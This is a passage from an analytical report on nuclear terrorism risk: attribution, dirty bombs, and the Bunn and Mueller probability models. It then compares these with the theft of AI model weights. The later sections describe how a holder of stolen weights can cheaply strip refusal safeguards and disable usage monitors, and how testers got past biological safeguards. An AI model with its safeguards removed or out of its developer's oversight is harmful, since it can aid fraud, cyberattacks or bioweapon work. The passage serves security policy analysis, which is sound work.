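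The transfer might still tempt a hostile government if it expected to remain anonymous. Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, summarise a study that tested this expectation against the record of ordinary terrorism. The study counted how often the perpetrators were identified in a database of more than 18,000 attacks around the world between 1998 and 2008 (*Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, The Wilson Quarterly).

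Investigators traced only 40 to 45 percent of all attacks, depending on how one codes the cases, according to a review of the study for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. The rate rose with the number of deaths. Investigators traced 73 percent of high-casualty attacks, according to the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a policy brief on the study. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, Lieber and Press found a rate of 97 percent.

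After identifying the group, the victim must connect it to a government. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Lieber and Press considered this the easier step. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have several sponsors, and in 2013 only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A victim could therefore identify the responsible government largely by elimination.

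The list of suspects has since grown. Iran, which the United States has long designated a sponsor of terrorism, had accumulated enough highly enriched uranium for several weapons by June 2025. The United States also put North Korea, which has a nuclear arsenal, back on its list of sponsors in 2017. Three suspects are still very few, but elimination alone would no longer identify the culprit.

The attribution figures also come from attacks for which the group often wanted credit, whereas a government's proxy would have orders to keep quiet. A president would also want much stronger proof before destroying a country than researchers need to attribute an attack in a database. But a nuclear attack would set off a far larger investigation than any attack in the database did, so the attribution rate for nuclear attacks could be higher or lower than 97 percent.

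The exact chance of exposure matters less for deterrence than it may seem. Even a one-in-two chance ought to deter a leader from making a transfer, because he would be risking his regime and his life. The main exception would be a leader who expected to lose both anyway, in a war or a revolution, and wanted revenge.

Tracing also works better against deliberate transfers than against thefts. Litwak distinguishes deliberate transfer from leakage, in which material escapes a state's control without its consent. Laboratory analysis may identify which country uranium came from, but it cannot by itself show whether an official gave it away or a thief took it. Global Security Review mentions a Moldovan lawyer whom police caught in 2011 trying to sell highly enriched uranium that very likely came from Russia. Nobody was going to threaten Russia with nuclear retaliation over that case. Allison has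 asked whether leaders would guard their material better if they expected to be held responsible for stolen weapons too, but such a threat is hard to believe when the careless state is a major nuclear power.

This evidence is more reassuring if terrorists need a government's help to get a nuclear weapon. Bunn and Wier (2005), in *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism*, criticise analysts who think the danger is vanishingly small unless a nuclear-armed state sponsors the group. Lieber and Press's study would nearly settle the debate if those analysts were right, but if terrorists can succeed without a state sponsor, it rules out only one of the four routes, and theft remains possible.

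### Dirty bombs as a test of demand

Dirty bombs are far easier to make than nuclear weapons. If many groups wanted a nuclear weapon and lacked only the means, some of them should have tried a dirty bomb instead. Yet no group is known to have set off a dirty bomb that spread radioactive material, although there have been threats and a few plots.

The result is strong evidence against the view that terrorists are generally eager for nuclear weapons. A group that wanted panic and publicity could have had both at modest cost. The Nautilus Institute's *Manifestations of Power in Understanding the Risks of Nuclear and Radiological Terrorism* suggests that few have tried because terrorists fear radioactivity too, and most have no motive strong enough to overcome that fear.

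The same work also argues that the few groups with a strong enough motive would probably want a true nuclear explosion. A group that wants to kill a hundred thousand people might ignore dirty bombs because they kill too few. The absence of dirty bombs is therefore good evidence about groups that want attention, but much weaker evidence about apocalyptic or punitive groups, which matter most.

Supply may still affect how often such attacks occur. *Atoms for Terror* (2013) argues that a country becomes more vulnerable to nuclear and radiological terrorism as its nuclear programme grows, because there is more material to steal, more targets to attack and a greater shock if an attack succeeds. Such a link would be surprising if terrorists had no interest in these attacks. But the argument covers attacks on nuclear facilities as well as the use of stolen material, so it relates only loosely to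 demand for dirty bombs.

Two incidents in April 2026 seemed to suggest that demand was rising in Europe. The Atlantic Council's *Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer hypothetical. Europe needs to respond* describes them as radiological incidents within hours of each other on 17 April. Polish border guards at Medyka stopped a Ukrainian woman carrying a radioactive banknote, and an Islamist group released a video of men in protective suits launching drones, supposedly carrying radioactive material, at the Israeli embassy in London.

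Neither case is convincing evidence of radiological terrorism. *Napromieniowana waluta na zakup auta* (Siwicki, 2026), the border guard's account, dates the Medyka case to 15 April. One $100 note gave off 1,905 times the background level of radiation, from an isotope that doctors use in treatment. The woman was carrying $9,900 and said it was for a car. The guards consulted Poland's atomic energy agency, refused her entry and sent her back to Ukraine with the money, which is not how they would have treated a suspected terrorist. The Atlantic Council and Kravchenko's *A banknote with 1 905 times the radiation limit was found* describe the reading as 1,905 times the permissible threshold, which would be much more alarming than the same multiple of natural background.

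In London, the group boasted of "radioactive and carcinogenic" substances, according to Jewish News' *Police confirm investigation after video claims Israeli embassy targeted by drones*. Police closed Kensington Gardens and found several discarded items, including two jars of powder. The Metropolitan Police's *Kensington Gardens reopened following police search* reports that officers identified no harmful substance and that nobody had attacked the embassy. Detectives were still investigating whether the items were linked to the video.

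The London case is evidence that a group saw value in the fear of radiation. But the group had little need of real radioactive material, because a video and some harmless powder were enough to close a royal park for two days. The case is closer to Melley's point about al-Qaeda than to a failed dirty bomb. The Atlantic Council also worries that terrorists could use Iran's missing HEU in a dirty bomb, but HEU is only weakly radioactive, so it would be a poor choice for that and is valuable to terrorists mainly as material for a nuclear explosive.

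### When lack of interest is an effect of difficulty

A group's wish for a bomb also depends on its chance of getting one. The physicist Michael Levi develops this point in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007). He argues that a terrorist planner must get past every obstacle without knowing which will defeat him, and that the way around one often makes another worse. Recruiting more specialists may solve a technical problem, for example, but it also increases the chance of recruiting an informer. In Levi's view, analysts tend to miss this because they judge each defence separately and call it useless once they find a way around it.

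Imperfect defences can therefore discourage a group even if none is certain to stop it. A failed attempt would waste the group's money, and could also expose the whole organisation and humiliate its leaders. Bunn agrees that fewer groups will try if success looks unlikely.

Some invented numbers show how this can disguise itself as a lack of interest. Suppose a nuclear project would use up the people and money needed for five successful ordinary attacks, each worth one unit to the group. A group that mainly wants publicity values a nuclear success at 20 units, and an apocalyptic group values it at 500. Ignoring the extra costs of failure, each should try only if

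chance of success × value of success > 5.

The publicity-seekers will try to get a bomb only if their chance of success is above 25 percent, while the apocalyptic group needs only 1 percent. If weak security makes the chance 30 percent, both will try. If better security lowers it to 5 percent, the publicity-seekers will drop out without approaching a nuclear site. An observer would find no failed theft by them and might conclude that they had never wanted a bomb, although they would want one again if security got worse.

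The example also shows that better security first deters the groups that are only moderately interested, leaving those that would try even if they were very unlikely to succeed. This helps explain why there have been so few recorded attempts and why the groups that did try were so extreme.

A group's structure also affects the odds. Brecht Volders, a Belgian political scientist, has studied the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos to see what organising a bomb project would demand of terrorists. The work benefits from open discussion among specialists, who need to learn from one another's mistakes, but secrecy requires small cells that know little about each other. Oppenheimer could let his scientists at Los Alamos talk freely because an army guarded the site. A terrorist leader would have to choose between a project that works well and one that stays hidden. A leader who distrusts his subordinates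 may decide not to start, which would also look like a lack of intent from outside.

Global Security Review concludes that deterrence against nuclear terrorism "for now, is holding", but concedes that perhaps no group has ever seriously tried. The years after the Soviet collapse give some evidence of whether groups were discouraged or simply uninterested, because the chance of getting nuclear material rose sharply then, or at least seemed to. Aum went looking in Moscow in 1992, and al-Qaeda began its search in Sudan a year later. The timing fits the idea that interest grows with opportunity, although both groups were expanding in those years for other reasons. But newspapers around the world were reporting on badly guarded Russian material, and hardly any other groups are known to have gone after it. If strong security had been deterring many interested groups, far more of them should have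 tried to buy material in the 1990s. Security has probably discouraged some groups, but most seem to have had little interest in nuclear weapons.

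## Probability estimates and what decades without an attack show

Several analysts have tried to estimate a single probability from the evidence on intent, theft and bomb-building. Their estimates range from better than even odds within a decade to one in 3.5 billion per attempt, mostly because they depend on inputs that nobody can measure. The calculations multiply these inputs, so modest disagreements about each one produce a very large disagreement about the result. Eighty years without an attack is evidence against the highest estimates but is little help in choosing among the lower ones.

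### Bunn's model

Bunn's 2006 model assumes that two groups want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of getting one. Each has a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one, which gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 attempts a year. Every attempt takes one of the four routes, each with its own chance of success.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Share × chance |
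|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider theft | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Insider theft | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

An average attempt therefore has a 20 percent chance of getting a weapon or enough material. (The paper's printed sum has 0.5 for supply by a state, but this is a misprint, since only 0.05 produces the paper's own total.) The group then has a 40 percent chance of ending up with a bomb that works and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. A year passes without an attack only if every attempt in it fails, so the calculation runs:

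chance per attempt = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

chance per year = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

chance per decade = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29

Bunn estimates that an attack would cause $4 trillion in damage, so the expected loss is $1.17 trillion per decade. He presents the figures as one plausible example and invites readers who disagree to substitute their own.

Some of Bunn's inputs are easy to question. He counted three to six known acquisition attempts over the previous fifteen years, which is 10 to 20 percent per year for each of two groups. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. With only the known attempts, the ten-year risk falls to between 11 and 21 percent, so between a quarter and three-fifths of his total comes from attempts he assumed went undetected. Insider theft contributes nearly half of the chance of getting material, although Bunn found no confirmed insider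 theft that terrorists had instigated. He also concedes that a 20 percent success rate on the black market may look high, given how often swindlers had sold worthless material, but argues that buyers can now get hand-held devices that detect real nuclear material.

The model is more reliable for comparing policies than for estimating absolute risk. Suppose better security halves the success rate of both kinds of theft, cuts black-market success by 40 percent and discourages a fifth of attempts. The ten-year risk then falls from 29 to 14 percent. Both figures depend on every input, but the proportional reduction does not depend on how hard a bomb is to build or deliver. Someone who thought a group with material had only a 1 percent chance of building a bomb could still accept that these measures would cut the risk by more than half.

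### Mueller's twenty steps

Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, uses the same kind of multiplication to reach a very different answer. He considers the route most analysts think most likely, in which a group steals HEU and builds its own device, and lists twenty things that must all go right. For example, the group must find a poorly guarded source and must corrupt insiders who then stay loyal. It must also assemble a skilled team without anyone noticing that the members are missing, and nobody may leak the plan during months or years of work. He assigns the same probability of success to every step.

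| Chance at each step | Chance of passing all twenty |
|---|---|
| One in three | 1 in 3,486,784,401 |
| One in two | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 90 percent | about 12 percent |

Mueller considers even odds at each step absurdly generous to the terrorists and one in three somewhat more realistic. The 90 percent row is not his, but it shows how much the result depends on the odds chosen for each step. Bunn's 5.6 percent per attempt corresponds to about 87 percent at each of twenty steps, so he and Mueller would disagree about whether a serious group typically clears a hurdle 87 percent of the time or only a third of the time. That disagreement is real, but it sounds much smaller than the gap between their overall odds of one in 18 and one in 3.5 billion.

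The number of steps is also a choice. Mueller says he could have made his list longer, and that one entry could as easily have been three. Splitting it would add two steps and, at one-in-three odds, reduce the final chance ninefold to about one in 31 billion, even though the terrorists' task would be the same. Anyone who divides the work more finely has to raise the odds for each part to compensate. Lists of different lengths can give similar answers if their odds differ. Mueller cites Jenkins, who got 12.5 percent from three barriers at even odds, and Levi, who got about 10 percent from ten barriers with an 80 percent chance of overcoming each.

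Using the same probability for all twenty steps and multiplying them together also assumes that passing one step doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Mueller tried to choose steps that were effectively independent. He accepts that a few are not, but replies that even if the terrorists' chance of success were a thousand times higher, it would still be only one in 3.5 million. That allowance may be far too small, because a group's competence probably affects its chances at most of the steps.

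Suppose half of all groups are weak and have a 10 percent chance at each step, while the other half are capable and have a 90 percent chance. The average at each step is 50 percent, which seems to imply a one-in-a-million chance of passing all twenty. But a capable group passes them all about 12 percent of the time, so a group picked at random has about a 6 percent chance, more than 60,000 times higher. The mistake is to keep using 50 percent after the first step, when most of the remaining groups are capable. These figures are invented, and Mueller could reply that no terrorist group is that capable. Success at one step can also make another harder. Mueller points out that a group that recruits for loyalty will keep its secret better but may build a worse bomb.

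Mueller allows for failed groups trying again by repeating the whole plot. At even odds for each step, a hundred complete attempts would have a combined chance of about one in 10,000, and he adds that each failure would help the authorities close a gap. But a group can also repeat a single step, such as approaching another seller or replacing a bad machinist. With two tries at every step, its overall chance would rise from one in a million to about one in 315, and with three tries it would be 7 percent. Real groups would not get that many chances, since failure at several of the steps means arrest, but al-Qaeda did keep looking for uranium for years after its first attempt failed.

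A group could also be given a weapon by a state or steal a finished one, and Mueller's figure leaves out both routes. He argues that they replace many small hurdles with one very large one, and most of the analysts he disagrees with also think they are less likely to succeed than building a weapon. Including them would raise the total probability, though perhaps not by much.

Mueller calls his estimate tentative and perhaps only illustrative. His more considered view is that the odds may not be as low as one in 3.5 billion but are far below one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand per attempt, Bunn's rate of 0.6 attempts a year would mean a risk of only 0.6 percent and an expected loss of about $24 billion per decade. At one in 3.5 billion, the expected loss would be about $7,000 per decade. Yet Mueller supports securing the world's fissile material, keeping reliable inventories of it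 and developing the forensic science to trace it. These measures cost far more than $7,000, so his policy advice makes sense only if the odds are much higher than one in 3.5 billion.

### The Lugar survey and Allison's bets

Other forecasters have estimated the overall probability directly. In late 2004 and early 2005, the office of Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, surveyed 85 specialists in weapons proliferation and security. It asked them for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years. The average answer was 29.2 percent and the median was 20 percent.

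The survey average is almost identical to Bunn's result, a match he attributes to chance. The two figures also measure different things, because the survey question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists. However, 79 percent of respondents thought terrorists were the more likely attackers.

Scouras argues in *Framing the Questions* that the average hides the most important finding, that the experts disagreed. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. The survey did not collect the respondents' reasoning or assumptions, and Scouras doubts that anyone is an expert on everything the question involves. The ten years passed without a nuclear attack, which rules out only the answer of 100 percent.

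The average was nevertheless widely cited, sometimes inaccurately. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects examples of how others cited the survey. One economics paper misreported the 29.2 percent as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. A Bellona Foundation news post reported a 70 percent chance of a "nuclear terrorist act", but that figure was the survey's combined risk for nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological attacks. Baxter and colleagues found few critical comments. In one, Carl Bialik of The Wall Street Journal argued that arms experts tend to overstate risks because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable.

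Allison, one of the people surveyed, had already made a higher forecast. In his 2004 book he wrote that terrorists would "more likely than not" explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within a decade unless governments did significantly more to prevent it. He bet several sceptical colleagues $51 to their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would take place before the end of 2014, and lost.

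In 2018 Allison defended the forecast by comparing it to a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. We learn very little about the coin from one toss that comes up tails, and two tails in a row would happen about one time in four. He concluded that it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack to show statistically that he had been wrong.

Allison is right that one decade without an attack could not refute his estimate, but it could still make the estimate less credible. Someone who in 2004 thought his estimate and a risk close to zero were equally likely to be right should, by the end of 2014, have given his estimate only a one-in-three chance.

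In the 2018 article, Allison considers whether the United States had avoided an attack through luck or by reducing the risk. He gave policy a lot of credit, but thought that new dangers, such as North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of American cooperation with Russia, had offset the gains. He therefore stood by his original odds and put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher, but that decade also passed without an attack.

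If gains and losses cancelled out, the first decade without an attack was mostly luck. Yet Allison also writes that preventive work had "prevented the future we feared", which is hard to reconcile with unchanged odds. Policy may well have changed the odds, but his forecast assumes no overall change. He admits that he based the forecast on intuition and may have slipped into advocacy because he cares so much about the subject. He also says it matters little whether the true figure is 51 percent or 15 percent, because the consequences would be devastating and the remedies are cheap.

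Critics also asked how nuclear terrorism could be both inevitable and preventable, as Allison's book argued. He borrows an answer from the investor Warren Buffett, whose insurance companies refuse to cover such attacks. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, one is 99.5 percent likely within fifty years, but cutting the annual chance to 1 percent gives the world a 60.5 percent chance of avoiding an attack for that long. This resolves the apparent contradiction but provides no evidence for either rate.

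### Whether such numbers mean anything

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that estimates of the likelihood of an attack differ by up to nine orders of magnitude and concluded that such numbers are misleading. They took the two extremes from Allison and Mueller and treated both as annual probabilities, but Allison's figure is per decade and Mueller's is per attempt. Correcting this makes little difference. Allison's 51 percent per decade is about 7 percent a year, and Mueller's lowest figure, at 0.6 attempts a year, is about one in six billion a year, so Allison's estimate is still some 400 million times Mueller's. If Mueller had used even odds at each step instead of one in three, the ratio would be about 120,000, so that one debatable choice accounts for about three and a half of the nearly nine orders of magnitude.

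Downes and Hobbs's main argument would hold even if the estimates were closer together. Analysts can estimate some probabilities from frequencies, as insurers do with car accidents. For rarer events, they can use judgement informed by data about similar cases. Downes and Hobbs think nuclear terrorism has too few similar cases even for that. They call it a "virtual risk", a category they borrow from the risk scholar John Adams, and give an alien invasion as another example.

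Downes and Hobbs also object to the type of model that Bunn and Mueller use, which treats an attack as a fixed chain of events, each with its own probability. Engineers use such models to study the safety of nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at measurable rates and do not respond to safety measures. Terrorists change their methods when security improves. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and a similar number of civilians died. Experts must also supply these models with probabilities for what a group will decide to do. Downes and Hobbs argue that a good model should produce those probabilities itself, since its purpose is to understand terrorists' decisions.

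Bunn acknowledges that a group might respond to better security by recruiting more people or buying better weapons, but his model cannot represent this. His 14 percent estimate of what better security would achieve may therefore be too optimistic.

The comparison with aliens goes too far, because researchers have some evidence about nuclear terrorism. They know of groups that looked for nuclear material, smugglers who had some, and sites that guarded it badly. This evidence is too thin to support an estimate as precise as 29 percent, but it makes some estimates more believable than others. Even if governments decline to give a number, their decisions about how much to spend on guards imply some view of the risk.

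Downes and Hobbs still recommend using models to structure the discussion and find out where experts disagree, preferably with groups of experts supplying the figures instead of one analyst. Comparing Bunn with Mueller helps in this way by narrowing a dispute over widely varying totals to one about how often a capable group would overcome an ordinary obstacle.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reviews how officials and scholars have assessed the danger since the 1940s. It notes that there is little data on actual nuclear terrorism, some on past attempts to get nuclear weapons, and a great deal on terrorism in general. The Academies' earlier reports had largely concluded that probabilistic methods could not represent an adversary's intentions, but their 2016 report on the Fukushima reactor accident accepted that risk assessments could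 include them. Governments still have no agreed international method for assessing the threat.

For much of the period, official assessments described the risk in words instead of numbers. According to the National Academies, American intelligence estimates in 1976, 1977 and 1986 concluded that a few terrorist groups were capable of making a nuclear bomb but were unlikely to, because of constraints on their behaviour. In these estimates, the main reason for the low risk in those years was a lack of intent. No attack followed, so this forecast has held up at least as well as the numerical ones.

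### What twenty quiet years show

The absence of an attack is evidence about the risk, and its strength is easy to calculate for any particular estimate. At Bunn's 3.4 percent a year, the chance of twenty years without an attack is

(1 − 0.034)^20 = 0.50.

Such an outcome is no more surprising than a coin landing tails. If the true risk had been close to zero, twenty quiet years would have been almost certain. Someone who in 2006 was evenly split between the two views should therefore now give Bunn's figure a probability of

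(0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

For this person, the risk over the next decade has fallen from about 15 percent to about 10 percent. The years without an attack are meaningful evidence, but people who started with very different estimates will still disagree. Someone who was 90 percent sure of Bunn's figure should now be 82 percent sure, and someone who gave it a 10 percent chance should now give it 5 percent.

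Only the years since 2006 are new evidence about Bunn's estimate of 3.4 percent a year, because he knew that no attack had happened by then when he chose his inputs. His model also predicts no attacks before the late 1980s if no capable group wanted a bomb until then. Applying his rate to every year since 1945 gives only a 6 percent chance of 81 years without an attack, but for these reasons that figure is not good evidence against his estimate.

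The record is more useful for ruling out high risks than for measuring low ones. If the risk had been above about 14 percent a year, the chance of twenty years without an attack would have been less than 5 percent. Twenty such years would be about 99 percent likely if the risk were one in a thousand per attempt, and practically certain if it were one in 3.5 billion. No realistic number of further years without an attack would be enough to distinguish between these last two estimates, although the difference matters a great deal for how much to spend. A sceptic who argues for the lowest estimates therefore has to rely on the twenty steps, or something like them, as well as the record.

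A decade without an attack should lower an estimate more when opinions vary widely, as they did in the Lugar survey. Suppose someone gave every answer in the survey equal weight and assumed that each applied to any decade. One decade without an attack would make the high answers less credible, so this person's estimate for the next decade should fall from 29 percent to about 20 percent.

All these calculations assume that the risk stayed constant, which is what Allison's question about beating or changing the odds puts in doubt. Suppose that in 2006 someone gave equal weight to three views:

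- Bunn's figure was right and has stayed right.
- It was right at first, but better security soon cut the risk to 14 percent a decade, as in his example.
- The risk was always close to zero.

Twenty years without an attack have a chance of about 50 percent on the first view, 74 percent on the second and nearly 100 percent on the third. This person should now assign the three views probabilities of 22, 33 and 45 percent. Their confidence that the danger was real in 2006 has dropped only from 67 to 55 percent, and more than half of that 55 percent is for the view that policy reduced the danger. An official who credits security programmes and a sceptic who thinks they were hardly needed can therefore both cite the same twenty years as support.

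### Why the absence of attacks cannot identify the barrier

The decades without an attack are even less help in choosing among the explanations of denial, difficulty, lack of intent and disruption. In Bunn's model, the risk per attempt is directly proportional to the chance of getting material and to the chance of building a working bomb. Halving either chance, or the number of attempts, has almost the same effect on the total risk.

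| Version of Bunn's model | Risk per decade | Chance of 20 quiet years | Attempts expected in 20 years | Successful acquisitions expected in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 29% | 50% | 12 | 2.4 |
| Half as many attempts | 16% | 71% | 6 | 1.2 |
| Half the chance of getting material | 16% | 71% | 12 | 1.2 |
| Half the chance of building a working bomb | 16% | 71% | 12 | 2.4 |

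The last three rows correspond to lack of intent (or disruption), denial and difficulty. The absence of an attack is not, by itself, a reason to prefer one of these explanations to another. A government that took it as proof of the explanation it favoured might cut the programme that had kept it safe.

The last two columns show that acquisitions might provide better evidence than explosions. Bunn's original figures imply that since 2006 terrorists should have acquired a weapon, or enough material for one, between two and three times, but no case is known. If every acquisition would have become public, his figures give only a 7 percent chance that twelve attempts would produce none. The absence of known cases would then be much stronger evidence against his figures than the lack of an explosion. Halving the chance of building a bomb would not change the 7 percent, because the expected number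 of acquisitions would stay the same. Halving the chance of getting material would raise it to 28 percent, and halving the number of attempts would raise it to 26 percent.

The lack of known acquisitions therefore suggests that groups fail before they have material. The strength of this evidence depends on how many acquisitions would become known. A group that got enough uranium and then failed to build a weapon might never be noticed, and a government that lost the material might not know or might not disclose it. If half of the acquisitions that did not lead to an attack stayed secret, the evidence would still favour the early barriers over the difficulty of building a weapon, but by about two to one instead of four to one.

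This evidence can't distinguish between few attempts and a low chance of getting material on each attempt, since halving either would halve the expected number of acquisitions. Counting attempts could in principle distinguish them. The model implies twelve serious attempts since 2006, but the public record contains nowhere near that many. The closest candidates are the Pelindaba break-in and the secret filming of a Belgian nuclear official, and nobody has shown that either was an attempt to get bomb material. However, a dozen failed approaches to smugglers could easily have gone unnoticed, so the shortage of known attempts is only mild evidence that few groups tried.

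## What a thief must still do after stealing model weights

In Bunn's model, a group that gets enough fissile material for a bomb still fails 72 percent of the time, because it has to build a working device and deliver it. A thief who has stolen an AI model's weights has less left to do, though how much less depends on the intended harm. Fraud takes little more than a running copy of the model, but a thief who wants a biological weapon would still have to make it in a laboratory.

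### What the file contains

An AI language model is a very large calculation that turns text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of stored values, and produces the next fragment of text, over and over. The stored values are called weights, or parameters. Developers find them by training, which means adjusting them little by little over enormous amounts of text until the output is good. Training a leading model takes a research staff and very large data centres, but the result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

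*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes weights as the end product of the developer's entire investment. Whoever steals them can reproduce the model's abilities without doing any of the research. Stolen highly enriched uranium also saves a group the most expensive part of the work, but the group must still build a weapon from it, whereas stolen weights are much closer to a finished product.

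Stolen weights are not quite the whole product. Companies also build software that lets their models search the web, run programs and work through long tasks. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, the best such software raised the average success rate on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40 percent in late 2024. But outside developers had written that software, so a thief could probably find or write a substitute, and its advantage had shrunk by the time of the institute's latest tests. A thief also doesn't acquire the skill to train the next model, so the stolen copy will fall behind as the company produces better ones.

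### Running the model without its owner

The thief first needs hardware. Developers seldom publish the size of closed models, so the best public guide is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026). Using so few at once reduces computation, but the machine must still keep all of them in memory. They take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute, which fits on a portable drive but not on any single chip.

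According to *Kimi K3*, a guide by the rental company Vast.ai, one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has enough memory to run the model, and customers can rent servers of this class on demand. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial use and has published no minimum. The larger number is for a business that serves many customers at once, and a thief would not have those customers.

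If each chip rents for $10 an hour (an assumption, since prices vary), the server costs $80 an hour, or about $700,000 a year running continuously. Al-Qaeda was reportedly willing to pay $1.5 million for one purchase of uranium, enough to rent the server for more than two years. A thief who needed the model for only a day would pay less than $2,000. Hardware would stop most amateurs from running a model of this size for long, but not a criminal gang or a group with Aum Shinrikyo's money. It is a more serious limit for someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once.

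People who can set up such a server are far easier to find than weapon designers, because this is ordinary commercial work that Northflank sells help with. It is also much less dangerous and conspicuous than machining uranium or testing explosives, although a company that rented out the machines would have some record of who paid for them. A stolen closed model would be harder to run than Kimi K3, because weights are useless without an exact description of the calculations that use them. Closed developers generally don't publish that description, as open-weight developers do, so a thief who took only the weights would have to reconstruct it or find an insider who might be able to supply it.

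The thief would also want to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. AISI reports that anyone who holds the weights can do this cheaply, and can also switch off the separate programs that monitor a model's use. The developer cannot fix a weakness in the stolen copy, because it runs on someone else's machine. *AI Security Priorities* adds that the model keeps its full capabilities.

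Theft would undo much of the recent progress in safeguards. AISI's testers needed ten minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one leading system, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. Someone with the weights can skip that work. But the testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they examined, so a patient expert may not need to steal anything. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, might still protect a stolen model. AISI has seen early evidence that this can work but thinks it unclear how well.

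A developer also cannot monitor a stolen copy of its model. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described five cases in which scientists used Claude for risky biology and the company blocked them (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). If those scientists had been running their own copy, Anthropic could not have detected the use or intervened.

### Cyberattacks and fraud

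A running model can immediately start writing fraudulent messages or looking for flaws in software, because the work and the target are both digital. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

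Attackers still needed some skill at that point. Uren writes in the newsletter Risky Business that they could not simply tell an open-weight model to carry out a whole campaign, but that such models were speeding up experts' work. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) gives a similar account of VoidLink, which the security firm calls the first documented case of AI producing truly advanced, ready-to-use malware. Its developer had deep knowledge of security and worked from detailed specifications.

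That remaining barrier is getting lower. In late 2023, the models AISI tested could complete less than 9 percent of its apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later, the best models completed half of them, and one had completed tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. Both accounts of expert hackers predate Kimi K3, and a thief would presumably steal a better model than any available for download.

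A thief must also get past the target's defences. Companies can repair their software and banks can block suspicious payments, often with AI of their own. These measures reduce the damage, but a hacker who fails against one company can try another the same day, whereas a group whose only bomb fizzles has lost its uranium.

### Biological weapons and the laboratory trials

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But a model cannot grow a pathogen, so after the theft somebody must still make the weapon, which means obtaining the starting material, doing the laboratory work, and producing enough of the agent, and must then release it.

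Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, point out that governments can control fissile material, but biological threats start from things that are abundant in nature and require only common laboratory equipment. They consider practical skill one of the main barriers. Denying materials therefore protects less against biological threats than against nuclear ones, and more depends on whether AI can supply the skill.

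AI helps novices a great deal with the parts of biology that need only a computer. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on a range of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four test sets that experts had also taken, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

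The two public laboratory trials found much less. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot with ten Los Alamos laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three successes for the internet-only group, though its own description adds up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot is better evidence that such trials are possible than that AI helps.

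Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the larger and more informative trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks resembling the production of a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They turned off the programs that normally screen for dangerous biology, so in that respect the participants using AI were in much the same position as someone with stolen weights.

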